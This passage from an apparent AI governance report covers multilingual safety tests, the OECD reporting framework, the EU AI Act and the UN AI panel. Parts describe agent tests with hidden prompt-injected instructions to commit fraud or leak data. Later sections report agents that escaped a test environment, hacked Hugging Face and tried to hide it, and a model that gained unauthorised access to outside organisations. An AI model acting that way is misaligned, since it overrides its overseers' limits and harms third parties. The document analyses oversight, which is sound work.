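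These results are less precise than they look. The institutes ran most of the prompts only once, had few human graders for most languages, and let the graders see which model they were grading and what the AI judge had decided. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind today's frontier. Vij and colleagues present the exercise mainly as a way to develop a method, which seems right.

### The joint test of AI agents

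*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. The same nine members tested two models, a larger closed one and a smaller one with downloadable weights, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Each task involved either fraud or the leaking of private information. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the simulated tools that the agents needed for them.

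An agent passed if it refused a harmful request outright, or if it completed a harmless one without doing any damage. The Kiswahili results were poor:

| Task in Kiswahili | Number of tasks | Larger closed model passed | Smaller open model passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User openly asks for help with fraud | 64 | 39% | 19% |
| User openly asks for someone's private information | 29 | 21% | 0% |
| Harmless request, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction to commit fraud | 13 | 100% | 0% |
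| Harmless request, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction to leak information | 25 | 68% | 48% |
| Harmless but ambiguous request involving private information | 25 | 72% | 28% |

In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 51% of the 156 tasks and the smaller one passed 20%. Their averages across the nine languages were about 46% and 23%, so Kiswahili was not unusually bad. Both models were unsafe in every language, including English. Some failures showed incompetence rather than danger, because an agent also failed if it broke down halfway through a harmless task.

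Korea's team compared results on the same tasks in English and Korean. Fifty tasks passed in English but failed in Korean, while only nine did the reverse. This is better evidence of a language gap than the averages, although Korean is not a neglected language.

### What a country without a developer can add

Developers seem to accept the UN panel's finding that models are less safe in languages with little machine-readable text. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, cites emerging evidence that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with few resources and in prompts that mix languages. The joint tests support this general tendency, but the results did not strictly follow the amount of text available in each language. The models did badly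 on the tricks in Japanese despite the enormous amount of Japanese text online, and they did worse on privacy in English than in some of the other languages.

The agent test suggests that a large institute would still need Kenya's help if it translated its tests and used an AI model to mark the answers. The two AI judges' marks differed from the human markers' on about 40% of the Kiswahili tasks, and disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the earlier exercise, an AI judge did not classify an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. A developer that relied on automatic marking could therefore badly misjudge how safe its model is in East Africa.

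Local testers also know what to ask a model. Many people in Kenya and Tanzania keep and send money through their mobile phones, and a fraudster might write to them in Kiswahili, or a mixture of Kiswahili and English, claiming to have sent money by mistake and asking for it back. A model that refuses to write an English email from a fake bank might well write this message, because it doesn't look like fraud to someone who has never used mobile money. The ten-language test was not designed to check for this. Its prompts were translated from American and Japanese ones, and annotators working in Telugu had to assess a question about whether a resident of Yokohama was someone's father. The ten Kenyan fraud tasks, which included phishing and impersonation, were a step towards a better test.

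People do not need a frontier laboratory to produce such tests. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, supported by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, drew on 320 participants who submitted more than 42,000 attacks on AI models in African languages and mixtures of languages. The final collection contains the 4,216 attacks that remained after checking. Researchers can also test newer closed models through their public versions. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* used 4,900 matching pairs of English and Swahili prompts to compare bias and refusals in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

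But all of this happens after release or on models that anyone can download. If Kenyan testers found a month before release that a new model readily writes mobile-money scams, the developer would have time to fix the problem. This is the best practical argument for giving countries like Kenya some part in pre-release testing.

### Objections to sharing more, and possible replies

Developers have commercial reasons to limit access. Competitors would like to know how capable an unreleased model is and when it will come out, and each additional government with access makes a leak more likely. These reasons are much weaker once the model is public. Test scores from a released model would also reveal very little about how the developer trained it.

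Leaks of test material could do more harm. Criminals could use a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and a version of the model without safeguards would be more dangerous still. Leaked questions would also spoil the test for later models. In a paper for the network, summarised by the AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold the details of successful attacks and any material on weapons or hacking. This seems a sensible compromise, and evaluators could still safely share plenty with Kenya.

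National security is the hardest objection to answer. If a new model is very good at finding software flaws, any government that receives it early could use it to attack as well as to defend. The American government understandably wants to repair its own systems first, but this justifies a delay rather than permanent secrecy, and Kenyan banks and hospitals need time to repair their systems too. The remark about American companies is a claim to control, not really a security argument. Washington has used that control broadly. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

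There are at least three ways to widen the benefits of testing without handing a model to every government.

The easiest arrangement is to share results but not the model. Kenya could send a private set of Kiswahili prompts to the British or American institute, which would run them on an unreleased model and return the scores. The ten-language test worked much like this, in that Singapore ran the prompts and the other institutes marked the answers. Because the AI judges are unreliable, Kenyan speakers would have to read at least some of the answers, but they would not need to use the model. The developer and its home state would still have to agree.

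Secondments, in which Kenyan staff work temporarily at a larger institute, would build more skill but might not overcome the security objection. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar restriction would exclude both a Kenyan tester in London and their British colleagues.

A regional institute could pool scarce staff. Kiswahili is a national or official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so the three countries could reasonably share one testing team. Developers would then have one body to deal with. The governments would have to agree in advance on who hears about a dangerous result and how quickly. A regional institute would improve their testing of released models much sooner than it would get them access to unreleased ones.

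### What a small institute might cost

The joint tests are a better guide to the minimum cost than Britain's institute, whose funding few countries could match. Vij and colleagues name 46 contributors to the ten-language exercise, apparently grouped by institute, and about four of them seem to be from the Kenyan team. The same four people are also listed as contributors to the agent test. Singapore, which ran the prompts and analysed the results for everyone, had about twelve.

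A small institute that designs its own tests might therefore need around ten people: a few engineers, several testers fluent in local languages, and someone to explain the findings to ministers. At $60,000 to $150,000 per person, salaries and overheads would come to $0.6 million to $1.5 million a year. Computing power and travel would bring the total to perhaps $1 million to $2 million. These figures are assumptions rather than published budgets, and real costs could easily be double in a country that must compete with technology companies for engineers.

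Even so, the amounts are modest by international standards. Institutes in all 118 countries that had joined none of the seven AI initiatives would cost $236 million a year, at $2 million each. That is less than the UN advisory body's low estimate of $350 million for a global capacity-building fund, although the fund would have much else to pay for. The institutes would also need more than a thousand qualified staff, who would probably be harder to find than the money.

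A small team also has to choose its work carefully. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the French institute advised the network to first identify the decision a test will inform and what result would change it, and then to start with something quick. In Kenya, that decision might be whether a hospital should let patients use a particular model in Kiswahili. A team of ten could investigate this using the model's public version, without asking anyone's permission.

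## Company disclosure under the OECD reporting framework and the EU AI Act

Testing a model's public version does not reveal the developer's own test results, security measures or past incidents. The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, asks companies to disclose some of this information voluntarily, while the European Union requires it by law.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

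In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code came out of talks called the Hiroshima Process and lists 11 actions on matters such as assessing risks, reporting incidents and sharing information. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who was following the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

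The first version of the OECD framework had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, ranging from how a company defines an unreasonable risk to whether it supports digital literacy. The 2026 version, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has many more checkboxes, which should make companies easier to compare. It also covers how they set thresholds for severe risk, as the Seoul signatories promised to do.

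Several of the new questions matter to countries without a developer. Companies have to state whether any institute in the international testing network takes part in their evaluations, and whether they work with local partners to test neglected languages. They also have to state who can receive reports of incidents and other risks, but "public authorities" is a single box, so a company could tick it even if it reported only to its home government.

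### Who reports, and who checks

The OECD's table of submissions shows 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026, up to 19 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Meta, xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers reported in neither. Companies must be based in an eligible jurisdiction, so the Chinese developers' absence may not have been entirely their choice. Amazon reported in October 2025 but had not reported since, although reports are due every year.

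The higher total does not mean more frontier developers took part, because the OECD opened the second version to organisations that only use AI. The 2026 reports include submissions from the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Organisations in France, Japan, the United States and Canada wrote 29 of the 35 reports. The only report from a low- or middle-income country came from the Indian company Infosys.

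OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, which the organisation itself attests to, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for giving false information, but someone else would probably have to discover the false information first.

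### What the reports reveal

The OECD's first analysis, published in September 2025, found that larger developers had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones focused on specific risks and shared information through contracts with their clients (MLex, *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says*, 2025). This is plausible, but the analysis relied on companies' own reports, and large companies can also afford more people to write them.

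Hersey (2025) notes in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the 20 organisations analysed answered the first questionnaire very differently, partly because it was so loosely structured. Submissions also varied in length, with 10 pages for the Japanese company ABEJA and 23 for Amazon in a table in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

In 33 of the 39 answers in its *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic does little more than direct readers to other pages, mostly on its own website. In the other six, it reports, among other things, that it publishes a technical document with every new model and trains all its staff on its main safety policy. Anthropic has also signed an agreement to share information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum. The report does not explain how a government such as Nepal's would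 hear about such a threat.

Anthropic's report also contains no test results. The official could find some by following its link to the technical document for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's current model at the time, but that document was already public. The report is therefore useful mainly as an index. It is a poor record of what Anthropic told the G7 in April 2025, because the company can edit the linked pages.

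The 2026 form should produce better answers, since it asks companies to describe who decides whether to release a model and on what evidence. It also has boxes for isolated test environments and restrictions on internet access during testing, though a company can honestly tick these boxes and still set up a test badly.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* lists what every developer has to prepare:

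- technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results, for regulators who ask
- information on the model's abilities and limits, for companies that want to build products on it
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the content used for training

Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk from highly capable models that could spread widely and cause serious harm in the EU. The law presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model,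 assess and reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to Kroet (2025), Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation.

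Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories to the EU code of practice expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta did not sign, but it still has to obey the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does. Mistral and xAI have never answered the OECD's questionnaire, yet both signed at least part of the code, presumably because it is backed by law.

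### What the Commission can do

The Commission, mainly through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows it to request access to the model through the developer's servers, or to the source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would extend this access to the weights and the machines that run the model. The Commission could then have the fourth level of technical visibility, internal information, without relying on the developer to volunteer it.

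The Commission can then request a fix, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing access or supplying misleading information. The most severe formal penalty for giving the OECD a false answer is removal from a web page.

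The Commission says it intends to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers before resorting to its formal enforcement powers. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### How a small member state uses a shared regulator

Malta has fewer than 600,000 people and no frontier developer. If it alone threatened to ban OpenAI, the company could ignore the threat and lose little. But as an EU member, Malta can call on a regulator that controls access to a market of about 450 million people.

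If the Maltese authorities are investigating a tool that screens job applicants and runs on an American model, they can ask the model's developer for its technical documentation. If they still lack the information to finish the investigation, the AI Office has to supply what they need about the model. They can also ask the Commission to use its own powers, where this is necessary and proportionate. The Commission might then evaluate the model and, if the problem is serious enough, have it withdrawn across the EU. The rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, so nobody has yet tried this route in full.

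Pooling also saves staff. Of the 140 people at the European Commission's AI Office, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If each of the 27 member states built a team of that size, they would need 1,080 specialists in total. A panel of 60 outside experts, including people from Malta, Cyprus and Estonia, can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the office must decide within two weeks whether to act.

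In exchange, Malta leaves the final decision to the Commission, which alone can enforce the rules for general-purpose models and can refuse Malta's request. After an evaluation, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if there is serious concern about the EU as a whole, so a fault that affects only Maltese speakers might not qualify.

### Who receives the information

| Information | Commission | Member states | Public, including other countries |
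|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and test results | On request | On request | No right to see it |
| Notice that a model has passed the training threshold | From the developer, within two weeks | Through the Commission | No right to see the notice |
| Reports of serious incidents | From the developer | From the developer, as appropriate | No right to see them |
| Access to the model for evaluation | On request | Only through the Commission | None beyond the released version |
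| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies that build on a model also receive information about its abilities and limits. A firm in Nairobi that sells an AI product in the EU should therefore be able to get details that Kenya's government cannot demand.

The OECD publishes every answer in full, so Nepal and Germany can read the same report. The European Commission can get much better information, but most of it stays confidential, partly because companies would resist handing over test records and source code more strongly if competitors could read them.

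### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

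*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies by mid-October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies, but said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

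On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

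Some lawyers doubt that the EU AI Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so the rules might not yet have applied to an unreleased model that escaped while a company was testing it.

There are two reasonable arguments against reading the pre-release exemption broadly. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also refers to models that are not yet on the market, so it is hard to apply if a company was testing a model it already sold. The outcome may therefore depend on which model escaped and when it went on sale.

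If the lawyers are right, the strongest disclosure law for frontier AI does not cover some of the most dangerous work, when any developer tests a powerful model before anyone outside the company has seen it. The EU would then depend on voluntary disclosure for that stage, much as Kenya does.

### Could other regional blocs copy the EU?

The African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, include countries that would gain from a shared regulator. Their markets are much smaller than the EU's, and none has an equivalent of the European Commission. The figures below are approximate, with output measured at market exchange rates.

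| Bloc | People | Share of world output | How common rules take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 450 million | 17–18% | EU regulations bind companies directly |
| ASEAN | 700 million | 3–4% | Members agree by consensus and carry out the rules themselves |
| Mercosur | 280 million | 2–3% | Members agree by consensus, then write the rules into national law |
| African Union | 1.5 billion | 2–3% | Conventions bind only the states that ratify them |

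If other regional blocs copied the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, a company that seriously expected to be fined that much might prefer to leave the region. The fine would exceed a company's annual revenue from any region that provides less than 3% of its sales. If sales followed economic output, Mercosur and the African Union would probably fall below 3%, and ASEAN would be only just above it. Paid use of frontier AI is probably even more concentrated in rich countries than economic output is.

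Technology companies sometimes withhold products. In 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law, and in 2024 it held back some Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. But a company that withdraws gives up future customers and leaves room for competitors, including Chinese developers with downloadable models. A threat to withdraw is most believable when a rule is expensive to follow and the market is small.

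Legal powers may be the harder problem. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection needed only 15 ratifications but took nine years to come into force, from 2014 to 2023. That would be far too slow for frontier AI, but smaller groups can move faster. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa already has a competition authority that reviews mergers across its member states. Brazil, which makes up roughly three-quarters of Mercosur's economy, could pass its own law and invite its neighbours to join.

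American opposition is another risk. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code of Practice. A smaller bloc would face similar complaints and have much less trade to bargain with.

A more modest version looks feasible, in which a bloc requires developers to supply the technical documentation they have already prepared for the EU. A second copy would cost very little, so a company would have little reason to leave the bloc's market, although it might still worry about leaks. Governments could also buy AI services together and write disclosure requirements into the contracts. This would need no treaty, and a court could enforce the contracts. Neither approach would let a bloc inspect a model that a developer had not released there, but either could give its members better information than the OECD reports do.

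### Do countries outside the EU benefit?

Other countries can read the public training summaries, but these contain little information about what a model can do. These countries could benefit more from the changes companies make to comply with the Act. If the Commission makes a developer fix a dangerous fault, the developer may well fix it everywhere, because maintaining two versions of a model is inconvenient. Hersey found that companies reporting to the OECD often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This suggests that EU law affects company practice, although companies have an obvious reason to cite laws they must obey anyway.

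The EU's cybersecurity agency and its Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese models with downloadable weights alongside American and European ones, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Many poorer countries are likely to use the same models, so published results would save them work.

The European Commission looks for harm within the EU. It has no duty to find out whether a model writes mobile-money scams in Kiswahili, and even if it has a model withdrawn from the European market, the developer can keep selling it in Tanzania. Companies may also pass some compliance costs on to customers outside the EU, or delay a release worldwide while they prepare documents for the Commission. There is little evidence so far of large costs or benefits outside the EU, as would be expected only four months after enforcement began.

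Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Kenya could ask for such an arrangement, and its testing institute would be an obvious recipient. The EU could refuse, and Kenya would need a regulator that could keep the information secure and staff who could understand it. Developers could also send Kenya the information directly, since Article 78 restricts only what officials do with a company's secrets.

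## The UN scientific panel on AI

Governments that lack the European Commission's power to demand documents from AI developers have to rely on what others find out and publish. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to provide such information to all its members. The panel's 40 experts review the evidence on AI every year. They do not tell governments what to do, and companies do not have to answer their questions.

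### How the UN chose the experts

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, sets the rules for the panel's membership. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and none can work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The resolution also calls for regional and gender balance but sets no quotas.

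More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI during a five-week open call in autumn 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The UN's telecommunications agency, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reports. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly.

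The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a vote on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, a manager at a state-owned bank.

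The two votes against could not stop the appointments. But the United States is home to most frontier developers, and the panel can expect little help from the US government in getting information from them. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

### Where the members come from and whom they work for

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists 40 people, 17 of them from countries the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income. Two are from China, and there is one each from Brazil, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Senegal, South Africa, Türkiye and Uganda. This is a much larger share than in the network of testing institutes, where Kenya is the only low- or middle-income country among ten members.

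Rich countries still have more panel members per country. Fifteen members come from the 29 countries in the UN's Western group, and eight from the 54 in Africa. Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. At least five of the 17 are professors at universities in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland or the United States.

Seven members work for, or used to run, a sizeable technology company or a company that develops AI:

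| Member | Country | Company link |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director at Sberbank, a bank that also develops AI |
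| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing |
| Jian Wang | China | Founded Alibaba Cloud; now directs a research laboratory |

Four more members run or helped found smaller firms: Tuka Alhanai, Awa Bousso Dramé, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski. The UN's biographies are only a few lines long, so other members may have had company jobs too. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic, although Microsoft is one of OpenAI's biggest investors.

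These people give the panel some knowledge of how companies develop AI, but the companies themselves have no seat. Google DeepMind cannot send a replacement for Barral, and she cannot make commitments on its behalf. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a more formal arrangement, with an industry advisory council and a cap on the number of industry experts. The final resolution included neither.

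### Conflicts of interest and funding

Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. They also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it does not specify who should review them or when a member should stay out of a discussion. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Microsoft's employee took part when the panel assessed an accident at OpenAI.

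Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Oweke adds that governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. The digital office nonetheless now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies.

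The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI depends on voluntary contributions, which both governments and companies may make. In its July report, the panel thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund, but did not say how much each gave. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on the panel's links to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers cannot judge how serious these links are without amounts or individual declarations, but a shared donor is not evidence that anyone softened a finding, and the panel has not flattered OpenAI.

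### What the July report rested on

The General Assembly asked the panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on non-military AI. It gave members no right to test a model, question an executive or see an internal document. Members can consult outside experts informally, but developers decide how much to tell them. Barral and Nickel probably know things about their employers' models that their contracts forbid them to share.

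The members wrote the *Preliminary Report* in about a month and a half, using figures up to May 2026, as co-chair Maria Ressa told a United Nations press briefing. Almost all of its 386 references are to published work, including academic papers, Stanford's AI Index, benchmark scores collected by the research group Epoch AI, and estimates by the evaluation group METR of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. For the developers' safeguards, the panel relied on documents such as Anthropic's scaling policy, OpenAI's preparedness framework and Google DeepMind's safety framework. These describe what the companies say they will do, but the panel could not check whether they do it.

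In a press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN's digital office, overstated the report's verification by describing the realities in it as "independently verified". It is valuable that independent people selected and interpreted the evidence, but they could not check a developer's claims against its internal records.

### What the September brief rested on

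The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief is about an incident in summer 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform, during testing. It draws on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research.

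OpenAI knew the most about its own agents, but it also had the most to lose from a damaging account. Hugging Face had different interests and could describe what had happened on its own systems, so its disclosure provided a partial check on OpenAI's account. Hugging Face reported the break-in five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

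METR, which OpenAI had engaged, was the only outside investigator among these sources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explains that METR's review was meant to be brief and answer specific questions, without a full search for the root cause, as METR had made explicit. The panel's mandate did not authorize it to fill the gaps by asking OpenAI for more records.

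A Kenyan official could therefore have read much of the same evidence before the panel published. The panel added interpretation by comparing the accounts and relating them to research on why AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. This interpretation is useful to a ministry without specialists, but it still provides only the first level of technical visibility, which is reading what developers and their chosen investigators disclose.

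### Why there are no recommendations

At the July briefing, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and the other co-chair, replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that a report without recommendations could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

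There is a good case for this division of labour. A panel that proposed licensing frontier developers would give the American government another reason to dismiss its evidence, and its members might never agree on the proposal. But a large ministry can turn findings into policy much more easily than a small one. The September brief goes a little further by reviewing practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, but it leaves governments to choose among them. They are supposed to do that in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its annual report.

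### The criticism from Umeå

Some of the most detailed criticism of the panel comes from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. They do not oppose having a panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed it. A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it would stay independent of companies or governments. They said they had no evidence of capture.

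Tucker and colleagues compared the UN panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members with a conflict of interest. They also want the UN to pool donations, so that no government's money pays for a particular report.

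The panel has a fairly good answer to questions about its independence from governments. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and Tucker and colleagues asked whether the UN panel's work went through a similar approval process. The panel had already written in the July report that it exercised "full discretion" over the content. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the September brief, adds that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". It would also be hard to keep political interference secret among 40 people of 37 nationalities. None of the panel's published texts provides what the critics asked for on companies and donors, and an assurance that members have disclosed their interests privately does not answer the objection.

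Their complaint about opaque working methods is also largely right. Ressa described the July report as the minimum that all the members agreed on, but the report itself refers to "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Neither account explains how many objections it took to remove a claim. On the day the members were appointed, Britain had urged them to publish their procedures.

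The panel presented some conflicting evidence. It cited American data showing that employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect. It also listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. But it did not show where its own members disagreed, even though it describes documenting scientific disagreement as part of its mandate. The rushed schedule may excuse this omission in a preliminary report, but not in the first full report, due in 2027.

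Two other points in the July article seem overstated. Tucker and colleagues object that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gives much less attention to existing harms. Bengio's influence may well explain some of the emphasis, but most of the seven subject areas concern other things, including health, work, human rights and children. Tucker and colleagues also object that a panel worried about developers assessing their own work relied on evidence from developers and people close to them. This is true of the company policies. Their example of the growing length of tasks that AI can complete is weaker, because METR produces that measurement and is not a developer, though it often needs developers' cooperation.

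### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

The Umeå group wrote about the panel again in October. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accused the panel of presenting a company's failure as a technical problem. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a goal and weakly enforced limits, and the agents did what anyone should have expected. They think words such as "cheat" blame the software and take attention away from the people who built and tested it. They argue that existing corporate liability law gives governments enough reason to act without relying on a disputed theory about losing control of AI.

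Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* makes the related objection that Bengio's emphasis on extreme risks can serve as free advertising for AI companies, because it makes their products sound enormously powerful.

The panel's press release and brief contradict the strongest form of this charge. The press release says the "default interpretation and immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". A note in the brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The brief also discusses civil liability, but mainly to point out how hard it would be to establish causation and reasonable care. An outside expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, but he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

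The criticism of the panel's emphasis is more convincing. The press release calls poor security the immediate lesson, but describes the agents' behaviour as the "more insidious and grave concern" and discusses it at much greater length. A minister who reads only the headline, which is about loss of control, might ask for research on AI training when the country first needs a law that makes careless companies pay for the damage they cause.

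The two explanations are compatible, however. Weak security helps explain how the agents got out, while their training may explain why they looked for a way out and tried to hide what they were doing. Better security would reduce the danger under either explanation, and a company can be liable for training a system badly as well as for failing to contain it. The panel does not seem to have replied directly to either article.

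### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, another scientific review for governments, predates the UN panel. The countries at Bletchley Park commissioned it, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

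| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Could nominate candidates; all 193 could vote on the final list | About 30, plus the EU, OECD and UN, nominate advisers |
| Who writes it | The 40 members, with UN editorial staff | A team of invited experts |
| Who decides on the text | The members, by broad consensus | Bengio, as chair, after comments from the advisers |
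| Company input | Some members are company employees | Companies comment on drafts |
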